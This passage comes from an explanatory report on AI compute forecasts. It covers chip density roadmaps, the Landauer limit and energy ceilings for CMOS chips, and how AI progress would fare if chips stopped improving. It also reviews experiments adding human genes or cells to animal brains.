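| Expected date | Process name | Gate spacing | Cell height |
|---|---|---|---|
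| Now | 2 nm | 48 nm | 132 nm |
| 2028 | 1.4 nm | 45 nm | 115 nm |
| 2030–2031 | 1 nm | 42 nm | 98 nm |
| 2033 | 0.7 nm | 42 nm | 80 nm |
| 2035–2036 | 0.5 nm | 42 nm | 64 nm |
| 2038 | 0.3 nm | 39 nm | 50 nm |

On the roadmap, gate spacing hardly changes after 2030, but cells keep getting shorter, partly because designers plan to stack some transistors on top of others. Multiplying the two measurements gives a 3.2-fold gain in density by 2038, a doubling about every seven years. That is about as slow as recent progress in Apple's chips, so the roadmap projects continued slow growth. It is a plan, though, and chipmakers often run late. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a report from a major chip conference, says that improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl".

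### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information always produces heat. The argument is short:

1. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one.
2. Halving the number of possible states lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, by *k* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.
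3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. They gain it as heat, and the amount of heat is the temperature *T* multiplied by the entropy, or *kT* ln 2.

Room temperature is about 300 kelvin:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but the error doesn't affect their results. Cooling a chip lowers the limit, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

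Practical chips need much more energy than this because random thermal motion can flip a bit. The chance of a flip is roughly *e*^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place. If *E* is only *kT* ln 2, the chance is one-half, and the bit is useless. At 40 *kT*, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, it falls to about 4 in 10¹⁸. That is low enough for a chip that switches billions of transistors billions of times a second, if it can correct a few errors. Today's circuits use at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switch, about 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

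### A ceiling for ordinary chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient chips can become if engineers keep using CMOS, the kind of circuit in nearly all of today's processors. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

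They gave each quantity a range of the best values that engineers might reach:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

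The lowest number of switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and typically only a tenth of them switch at a time.

At the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so the chip does about 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times. Their typical result was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, because high energy use in either switching or wiring is enough to make the whole chip inefficient. The standard deviation was a factor of five.

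To compare this with the H100, they assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number's length in bits. A 16-bit operation then uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. At the slower rate of Koomey's law, chips would reach that ceiling in about 21 years, in the mid-2040s.

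Dally describes a tiny Nvidia test chip that came much closer to the ceiling, doing 9.6 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, about a fiftieth of the limit. But it ran at very low voltage, half of its inputs were zeros, and it had only 141 kilobytes of memory, far too little for a language model.

The estimated ceiling is probably too high for a complete computer. Ho and colleagues counted only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits and left out data transfers to DRAM. For the shortest wires, they also assumed that transistors are 2.5 nanometres apart, but imec expects a gate spacing of 39 nanometres in 2038. If spacing stays near imec's figure and every other input takes its middle value, the ceiling falls by a factor of about two and a half.

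The limit on chips' energy efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000, so energy was a small part of the total. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. Even if chips were free, that would be enough for at most about 10²² 16-bit operations, or 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit ones, at the efficiency limit. The million-fold price fall that Cotra allowed for would go from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which ordinary chips could not reach without much cheaper electricity.

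### Ways past the ceiling

**Stacking** puts more transistors above each square millimetre and shortens the wires between them. Stacked memory is already standard in AI chips. Stacked transistors, called CFETs, could enter production around 2033, according to imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*. Researchers have so far made them only in small numbers. Wong and colleagues reported 1,000 in a conference paper, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Stacking saves energy only by shortening wires, and each added layer produces more heat under the same surface.

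**Computing inside memory** avoids most of the fetching by multiplying by a network's weights in the memory cells that hold them. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) puts the energy of a DRAM access at about 200 times that of a multiplication and addition, so avoiding a fetch could save at most that much energy. IBM researchers ran speech recognition on an experimental chip of this kind in 2023.

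Companies already sell a less radical version, with memory right beside the processors. Cerebras, for example, makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer. *The xPU-athalon* (2026) found that moving data 161 millimetres across it took about 34,000 times less energy per byte than on an H100 system. The advantage applies only when the model fits on one wafer, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that on-chip memory alone is not enough for language models.

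**Brain-like chips** save energy because their artificial neurons send signals only when something happens, so most of the circuit is idle most of the time. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion such neurons, about 1 percent as many as a human brain. Nobody has yet trained a leading language model on such a machine. Conventional chips have also been catching up. *More than MACs* used data on 170 AI chips and found that some were approaching the brain's estimated efficiency per synapse, largely because they use numbers with fewer bits.

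**Optics** replaces wires with light, so there is no wire to charge. This works well for moving data between chips. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's Spectrum-X network switch, which has optical parts in the same package as the chip, is in full production. Arithmetic with light is at an earlier stage. The start-up Lightmatter showed in 2025 that its optical processor could run standard neural networks, but such processors still need electronics to store data and convert it to and from light.

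**Reversible computing** is the only one of these approaches that could in principle avoid the Landauer limit. If a circuit can work backwards from its output to its input, it has erased nothing and owes no minimum amount of heat. It must also recover the charge in its wires, which ordinary chips throw away with every switch. Charging a wire slowly wastes less energy:

energy lost ≈ (resistance × capacitance ÷ charging time) × capacitance × voltage²

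A circuit that takes ten times as long therefore loses about a tenth as much energy at each step. But doing the same work in the same time then requires ten times as many chips, which isn't worth the savings while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity. The London start-up Vaire Computing reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered some of its energy. Nobody has built a useful processor that runs below the Landauer limit. In MIRI's interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, the engineer said that rigorously measuring a circuit below *kT* would refute every theory of an unavoidable limit.

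### The energy to rerun evolution

The evolution anchor, Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems in history, is 10⁴¹ FLOP. At the ceiling for 4-bit numbers, it would take:

10⁴¹ ÷ (4.7 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ joules

People use about 5 × 10²⁰ joules a year from all sources, according to Ho and colleagues. Rerunning evolution would therefore take the world's entire energy supply for about 43,000 years, which equals the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in four years. If the ceiling were five times higher, it would take more than 8,000 years of the world's supply.

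The smaller anchors are far more affordable. This table uses 16-bit numbers, which make the evolution anchor 16 times as expensive:

| Anchor | FLOP | Energy with H100s | Energy at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustments | 10²⁴ | $20,000 of electricity | $100 of electricity |
| Lifetime, final median | 10²⁸ | $200 million of electricity | $1 million of electricity |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 14% of a year's world energy | 0.07% of a year's world energy |
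| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 14,000 years of world energy | 70 years of world energy |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 140 million years of world energy | 690,000 years of world energy |

Running a mind needs even less. Carlsmith's best guess is that it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is roughly what one H100 provides, and the electricity for an H100 costs about 7 cents an hour.

New kinds of hardware would not easily make the evolution anchor's computation feasible. A machine that erased only one bit per FLOP, at the Landauer limit, would be tens of thousands of times more efficient than the 4-bit ceiling allows, but it would still use 2.9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than half of the world's annual energy use. Only reversible computers, or a method that needs far fewer operations, could use much less energy.

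The cost of energy greatly weakens the claim that people could get AGI by brute force, repeating evolution's search without understanding what they were looking for. Even with cheap chips, the electricity would be too expensive. Energy cost is a much weaker objection to the claim that learning programs will reach AGI with more computation. If AGI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, today's chips are efficient enough, and chips near the ceiling would be efficient enough even for 10³².

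## If chips stopped improving, would AI progress stop?

If chips stopped improving, AI progress would slow, but it probably wouldn't stop as long as developers could afford to buy more chips each year. Better chips have contributed less to recent progress than higher spending or better methods. Progress would slow much more sharply if spending levelled off too, because researchers seem to need more and more computation to find better methods and to benefit from them.

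### Four factors

Effective compute, the computation available adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, is the product of four factors:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × share of capacity used × algorithmic efficiency

FLOP per dollar here means the computation a dollar would buy if chips ran at full speed. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. A method that gets the same result with half the computation doubles effective compute.

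Spending and price-performance have together raised training compute very quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year for notable models. Epoch AI's price series, described earlier, shows price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year. Dividing 4.1 by 1.49 leaves growth of about 2.75-fold a year, which comes mostly from higher spending but also from longer training runs. Given the uncertainty in the price series, it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3, and the two estimates cover different years.

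The share of capacity that developers use is harder to track. Engineers calculate it by dividing the arithmetic a model needs by the arithmetic its chips could have done in the same time at full speed. In 2023 Asterisk gave a range of 30 to 75 percent for training. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) gives a lower estimate of about 20 percent for recent large training runs, from Dan Fu, who leads the cloud company's work on low-level GPU software. Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* relays a report that xAI used just 11 percent of the capacity of some 550,000 chips, equivalent to about 60,000 chips at full speed. Use is low partly because larger groups of chips spend more time sending data to each other.

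This factor has a ceiling. The best rate Asterisk reported for Nvidia's A100 was about 60 percent, so a developer who went from 20 to 60 percent would triple effective compute, but only once. Spread over five years, that gain is about 1.25-fold a year.

Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency vary the most. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency improved 2.83-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate 2.1-fold a year for the same period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

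### Five years without better chips

Suppose price-performance stops improving today. The table uses the lowest of the three estimates for methods and assumes that developers keep using the same share of their chips' capacity:

| Scenario | Spending, per year | Price-performance, per year | Methods, per year | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trend continues | 2.75-fold | 1.49-fold | 2.1-fold | 47,000-fold |
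| Chips stop improving | 2.75-fold | No change | 2.1-fold | 6,400-fold |
| Spending levels off too | No change | No change | 2.1-fold | 41-fold |

Without better chips, developers would have about a seventh as much effective compute after five years as they would on the current trend. The current trend gives a 47,000-fold increase in that time, and they would need only a little over a year more to reach it. Spending matters far more. If it levelled off as well, effective compute would grow 41-fold in five years, an increase that takes about 21 months on the current trend.

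Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a training run as large as Grok 4's would cost about $500 million. If that grew 2.75-fold a year, a single run would cost about $80 billion after five years and $12 trillion after ten, more than a tenth of the world's annual output. Cotra's limit of 1 percent of the largest country's annual output is about $300 billion for the United States today. A single run would pass that limit after about six years, or sooner if the chips ran well below full speed.

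OpenAI's spending forecasts, which Whitfill and colleagues take from a report in The Information, imply that its computation will grow at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Once spending can grow no faster than the economy, most AI progress will have to come from cheaper computation and better methods. The end of Moore's Law would therefore slow AI progress more in the 2030s than it would today.

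### Do better methods need more computation?

The table assumes that methods would improve just as fast if computation stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They also changed parts of a small transformer one at a time to measure how much computation each later improvement saved.

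Most of these improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the individual gains suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 7.9 times when they combined the improvements. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder target, which required more computation from both designs.

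They then extrapolated to the training runs of 2023. At that scale, an early transformer would be about 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, would multiply that efficiency by another 3.7. Together the two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

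Part of the apparently steady progress in methods comes from growth in computation. A series of ever-larger transformers of the same design seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement when compared with smaller transformers of that design. This apparent progress would end if training runs stopped growing.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million adjustable numbers. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, although these models cost more to run.

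*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of dependence on scale:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the available methods and *T* is training compute. If *A* is larger than *T*, even a much better method doesn't help until developers get more compute. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work better at a fixed size, though nobody knows how many exist.

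Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues express this with a standard model from the economics of innovation:

yearly improvement in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the computation available for experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how much harder it gets to find new ideas as methods improve. If *E* stops growing, methods keep improving, but more and more slowly.

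A second version of their model includes researchers as well as experiments. With their estimates for OpenAI, the long-run growth rate of methods is:

growth of methods = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of computation + 0.67 × growth of staff)

The growth rates are logarithmic. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, methods improve 2.1-fold a year. This equals the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck. If chips stop improving, the rate of improvement in methods falls to 1.85-fold a year, or to 1.35-fold if spending also levels off.

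At these rates, five years without better chips would increase effective compute 3,400-fold instead of 6,400-fold. Five years without better chips or higher spending would increase it only 4.5-fold, about as much as eight months on the current trend. Progress in methods wouldn't slow this much immediately, and developers could still gain up to a factor of three by using their chips better. But staff might not keep growing 1.6-fold a year if budgets stopped growing.

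The calculation would be far too pessimistic if AI systems took over most of the research, because the research workforce could then grow much faster than any company can hire. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress.

### Dettmers's case for a halt

Dettmers, whose essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* appeared in December 2025, thinks that the slowdown is close and that better methods won't prevent it. His argument runs:

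1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help much less with moving data, and memory already takes up most of a chip's area.
2. The performance of GPUs per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, designers have relied on features that they can add only once, such as tensor cores, stacked memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.
3. Those features have now run out. Engineers can still improve whole racks of chips, but only until 2026 or 2027.
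4. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially more computation. Exponentially better GPUs used to supply it at a roughly steady cost. Without them, the cost itself grows exponentially.
5. Developers therefore have one or perhaps two more years of scaling left.

He adds that the transformer is already close to the best design that physics allows, so new designs can bring only small gains.

He had made a stronger claim years earlier, when he was a PhD student. In forum comments posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that AGI would be physically impossible on classical computers. He thought two more orders of magnitude of improvement were realistic and that better-designed networks might add one or two more. He thought only quantum computers might go further, and that the chance of AGI would peak between 2035 and 2037. But he required an AGI to make no "silly" mistakes. If it only had to solve problems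 better than people on average, he largely agreed with a more optimistic colleague.

The fourth step fits the scaling laws described earlier. The claim that better methods have little left to offer is much weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Dettmers's own work. In 2024 he took a small language model that fixed almost none of the software bugs in SWE-bench, a common test, and changed the program around it. When the model misspelled a function name, the program looked for the closest match, which raised the score to 7 percent. The score rose to 14 percent when the program also closed tags that the model had left open. Similar fixes brought it to 24 percent, almost level with GPT-4o, a much more capable model from OpenAI.

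Dettmers and his colleagues later trained a competitive coding model starting with only 32 GPUs. It learned from the output of a larger model, so someone else had already paid for much of the computation. Even so, he warns that better software could make large data centres lose their value, and points out that small Chinese companies have come close to the best models with far fewer resources. If he is right about that, progress depends less on new chips than the rest of his argument implies.

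### Fu's reply

According to Together AI, Fu argues that developers are far from the limits of the chips they already own. He says they use about 20 percent of their chips' capacity in training and less than 10 percent when running models, and that better software and 4-bit training could put much of the rest to use.

Using more of each chip's capacity would help training, but tripling the share used would be worth less than three years of improvement in price-performance at the recent rate. For running models, the low figure exaggerates the waste. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that a chip generating text spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its arithmetic circuits are idle even when the software is good. Much of the unused capacity Fu describes therefore results from the slow data movement Dettmers describes.

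Software can still make a large difference. SemiAnalysis recorded a 110-fold increase in 26 days in the amount of text that one AMD chip produced with a new DeepSeek model. But the gain was this large mostly because the software worked so badly at first, and engineers can't repeat it every month.

Fu also argues that released models lag behind the newest hardware because developers trained them on older chips. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 provided roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and many of them had only recently been installed. Nesov describes one cause of the delay in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. A company can't offer a much larger model to all its users until it has enough new machines to run it, so it makes sense to use the first machines to train that model.

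The lag could keep AI improving for only a year or two after chips stopped improving, while developers finished installing the last generation and training models on it.

When Dettmers and Fu debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, they agreed that AI agents were already useful for demanding work. Dettmers thinks agents should write more than 90 percent of code and text. His doubts about AGI depend partly on his broad definition of it.

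### What has happened since

The price data described earlier don't support Dettmers's claim that GPUs stopped improving in 2018, although most of the recent growth came from one new generation of chips. He is right that designers can't keep halving the number of bits used to store each number, so his warning about future chips is more convincing than his description of past ones.

AI systems have continued to improve. Epoch AI combines many test results into one index. GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend of about 14 a year since 2024.

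Scores on individual tests rose even more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system solved about 5 percent of the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, and that Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected set in September 2026. On the game-like ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to Astra's 62.7 percent under standard conditions in September.

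Progress had therefore not plateaued by late 2026. Dettmers's forecast could still prove right, because its two years run until the end of 2027. The continued progress also doesn't show what would happen without better chips, since developers had more and newer chips every quarter.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out how much a slowdown in computation would delay AI. They used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's computation also grew at a steady rate. From these two trends and the model of methods described above, they derived a simple rule:

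future growth of horizon = past growth of horizon × (future growth of computation ÷ past growth of computation)

If computation grows half as fast, the horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Including researchers in the model makes little difference, because halving the growth of computation still slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent.

They tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. Ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families.

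If spending follows OpenAI's forecasts, AI would succeed at month-long tasks 50 percent of the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. The delay would be seven years for an 80 percent success rate. For week-long tasks at 50 percent, it would be two years, or seven if extra computation helps less as models grow. These forecasts assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, so the delays would be longer if chips stopped improving.

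The dates may be too late, however, because progress has sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reported in January 2026 that the time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, although a later correction reduced some recent values. If growth in computation did not speed up to match, the horizon depends on more than computation, and a slowdown might cause less delay than Whitfill and colleagues predict.

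Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, also expects a slowdown. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essay series on AI and computation, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

### Two older forecasts

Sarah Constantin considered the end of shrinking transistors in "The Transistor Cliff", a 2023 essay in Asterisk. She started from four quantities:

training compute = training time × number of processor cores × speed of each core × share of capacity used

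Training runs already took months, so she expected little further gain from making them longer. She thought transistors would stop shrinking by about 2030. In one of her scenarios, stacking would keep Moore's Law going until 2040, and GPUs could become 100,000 times as fast as in 2022. In another, their speed would stop growing in 2030, when they would be only 100 times as fast.

In her most pessimistic scenario, memory keeps improving at its slow historical rate, and developers accept no more than a doubling of the time spent moving data. Training compute could then grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She wrote that this might mean waiting until 2040 for GPT-5.

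OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025. More importantly, Grok 4, from the same year, used about 200 times as much computation as Google's 2022 model PaLM, according to outside estimates. GPT-4, the largest model when Constantin wrote, was bigger than PaLM, but computation has still grown well over threefold since then. Developers got around the limit by buying more chips, each with its own memory, and by using faster stacked memory despite its cost.

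Constantin did not think the end of scaling would necessarily stop progress. Developers could still adapt existing models to new uses and find better designs. She thought the result might be a long period of little progress (an "AI winter") or even faster progress than before, but that it would be much harder to predict.

In *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), Peter McCluskey was more confident that computation would keep getting cheaper. He used estimates of the brain's computation from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s, which would have cost $1,000 to $1 billion an hour in 2015. He guessed that nobody would run an AGI until the price fell to between $100,000 and $1 million an hour. In the worst case, prices had to fall 10,000-fold, which would take until 2063 at 12 years for each factor of ten. With middle values, the hardware was already cheap enough in 2017.

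He then allowed 10 to 30 years for training. He expected developers to need tens to thousands of attempts at raising an AGI to the level of a five-year-old, each taking one to three years of brain-equivalent computation. He concluded that AGI would most likely arrive in the mid to late 2030s.

McCluskey expected the Landauer limit to stop the growth of transistor density in 2021 or 2022. This was a serious mistake, since today's circuits still use about 35,000 times the minimum energy set by that limit. His price forecast has done better so far. He predicted that AI computation would get ten times cheaper per decade, which means a dollar would buy about 26 percent more computation each year. Epoch AI measured faster growth than that between 2023 and 2025.

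### Could old designs keep getting cheaper?

McCluskey based his price forecast on experience curves, the observation that a product's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its total production doubles, because manufacturers waste less material and learn to run their machines faster. Costs could keep falling this way after transistors stop shrinking, but each doubling would take longer once sales levelled off. A factory that makes a million chips a year needs one year to double its first million, two years for the next doubling, and four for the one after that.

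Chips could also get cheaper once manufacturers had recovered the cost of developing them. A chip now becomes outdated within a few years, so its price has to cover the costs of the design and the factory in that time. If designs stopped improving, the same factory could make the best available chip for decades. For example, if half the cost of a chip is factory equipment paid off over five years, making the equipment last 15 years would cut that half by two-thirds and the chip's total cost by a third.

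Profit margins might shrink too, because competitors would have time to catch up with Nvidia. But a company that dominated a market with no new products might keep its prices high.

Electricity costs limit the savings from cheaper chips. At the 2023 prices given earlier, even if an H100 were free, computation would be only 11 times cheaper, before counting the building and cooling. That equals about six years of price-performance growth at the recent rate. It would make a 10²⁸ FLOP training run much easier to afford but make little difference to Cotra's largest anchors.

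## Can genetic changes make a brain more intelligent?

Santilli's alternative to cheap computation is a genetically modified brain. Biologists have enlarged the brains of mice and unborn monkeys by adding human DNA, and some modified animals have done better than usual on tests of memory or learning. In people, choosing among embryos could probably add a few IQ points, but none of these gains comes near a superhuman mind.

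The animal experiments mostly change one gene at a time, usually a gene that controls how the brain grows. Proposals for people instead rely on thousands of DNA variants that each have a tiny effect on intelligence.

### Growing a bigger brain

Neurons come from dividing cells called progenitors. A progenitor can make more progenitors or turn into neurons, so the size of a brain depends on how long its progenitors keep dividing. If every progenitor divided one extra time, the brain would have twice as many neurons. A small genetic change could therefore have a large effect, and biologists have looked for human DNA that prolongs this division.

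In 2020 Heide and colleagues took *ARHGAP11B*, a gene that only humans have, and added it to marmosets, which are small monkeys, along with the human DNA that switches it on. The fetuses grew a larger neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that people use for language and planning. It also had folds, although a marmoset's neocortex is normally smooth at that age, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*. Heide and colleagues examined only the anatomy of fetuses, so nobody knows how the monkeys would have behaved.

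Xing and colleagues tested behaviour in mice with the gene. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that these mice kept a larger neocortex into adulthood and had better cognitive abilities than ordinary mice. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ferrets with the gene kept making neurons for longer and ended up with more of them, but this study also examined anatomy, not behaviour. The mouse study is the best evidence that a gene that increases brain size can also improve thinking.

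### The macaques with a human gene

*Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) reports memory tests on monkeys given copies of a human gene. People whose *MCPH1* gene doesn't work are born with very small brains, so one might have expected extra copies of the human version to make a monkey's brain larger. The researchers used a virus to insert the gene into rhesus macaque embryos, producing eight monkeys with two to nine copies each. Five survived, two were lost in a premature abortion, and one died 76 days after birth. Three more monkeys inherited copies from one of the survivors, and the researchers killed them before birth to study their brains.

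The survivors' brains were no larger than usual, but they matured later. The cortex's grey matter, which contains most of its neurons, reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later than in ordinary macaques. Human brains also mature slowly, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the delay extended the period when the monkeys' brains could easily rewire themselves.

In the memory test, a monkey saw a coloured shape on a touchscreen and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. The modified monkeys chose correctly more often and reacted faster.

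Shi and colleagues call this result preliminary, with good reason. With so few animals, one or two clever monkeys could account for much of the difference. The modified monkeys were also born about a week early by caesarean section, and three of the five were twins. The inserted genes were far more active than the monkeys' own copies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the human sequence from that of having more of the protein. A better memory for shapes is also only a small part of intelligence.

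Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) later added another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, to monkeys. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, they reported changes in how the monkeys' brains developed and how the parts of the brain connected.

### A small switch

Some of the DNA that sets humans apart controls genes without being a gene itself. One example is HARE5, a short sequence that raises the activity of a gene involved in early brain growth. Other mammals have it too, but the human version changed quickly after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

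Mouse embryos with the human version of a DNA sequence grew brains 12 percent larger than embryos with the chimpanzee version, according to Duke University's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015). A critic told National Geographic that the method might have inserted several copies of the sequence in different parts of the mice's DNA, which could have caused the difference.

The same laboratory later used a cleaner method, replacing the mouse's own HARE5 with the human one. *Scientists Gave a Mouse a Stretch of Human DNA* (Tarita, 2025) reports that these mice had brains about 6.5 percent larger than those of ordinary mice. According to Duke University's *What Makes Us Human*, progenitors multiplied more when researchers put the human sequence into chimpanzee stem cells, and less when they put the chimpanzee version into human cells. This is convincing evidence that HARE5 affects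 brain growth. We don't know whether it affects intelligence, because tests of the mice's abilities were still under way in 2025.

Even if the same growth were possible in people, it might not raise intelligence much. Among humans, brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3. Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10 percent, and IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. A brain 6.5 percent larger would therefore raise IQ by about 3 points (0.65 × 0.3 × 15), and only if size itself caused the difference.

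### Human cells in mouse brains

Other researchers have transplanted human cells into mice instead of changing the mice's genes. In 2013 Han and colleagues put human glial progenitors, which develop into the brain cells that support neurons, into the brains of newborn mice. The cells spread and grew into astrocytes, a type of glial cell, and kept the large size and complex shape of human astrocytes that *Human astrocytes* describes. The mice developed stronger synapses and learned better than usual, according to *Modeling and Targeting Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*.

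Adding human neurons has been less successful. Researchers at the Salk Institute implanted mice with organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, and taught them to find the one escape hole among 20 on a circular platform. These mice made fewer mistakes on the first day than mice without the implants but soon lost this advantage, and Scientific American reports that they were no better at learning overall.

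A Stanford experiment from 2026 went much further. Kaganovsky and colleagues bred mice that lacked about 98 percent of their cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory, and filled the space with human organoids a few days after birth. Three months later, human tissue made up about 92 percent of the cortex in the seven mice they measured. Farahany and Seth (2026), in *Xenocortical mice*, discuss the results:

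- The mice could remember which parts of a maze they had already explored, as ordinary mice can. Mice with no replacement cortex could not.
- They were worse than ordinary mice at a test that required linking two events separated by a gap in time.
- They spent less time in the centre of an open chamber, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of anxiety.
- They showed no abilities that ordinary mice lack.

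The human tissue was still immature. Its electrical activity resembled that of a human fetus around the middle of pregnancy, and the experiment ended less than six months after the organoids began to form. Older tissue might do more, but so far a mouse with a mostly human cortex has only some of the abilities of an ordinary mouse.

### Why one gene does so little

It is much easier to damage a brain by changing one gene than to improve it. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that disabling a single gene left primates with extremely small brains (*Primate abnormal spindle-like microcephaly-associated knockout causes severe microcephaly and oligodendrocyte loss*). Deleting a DNA switch called HAR123 made mice less mentally flexible, according to Neuroscience News' *Genetic Switch May Be Key to Human Brain’s Unique Abilities*.

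The human brain probably reached its present size through many genetic changes. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* notes that researchers have identified about 3,000 regions of DNA that changed unusually fast in humans. Many of these may have nothing to do with the brain. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* identifies several hundred regions that may have contributed to the growth of the neocortex, many of them probably with small effects. To reproduce the full increase in brain size in another animal, researchers would have to find the right combination of changes.

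### Predicting intelligence from DNA

Differences in intelligence among living people also come from many small genetic effects, as well as from upbringing, health and schooling. To find the variants involved, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken cognitive tests or reported their education. They estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result, then add up the effects that one person carries:

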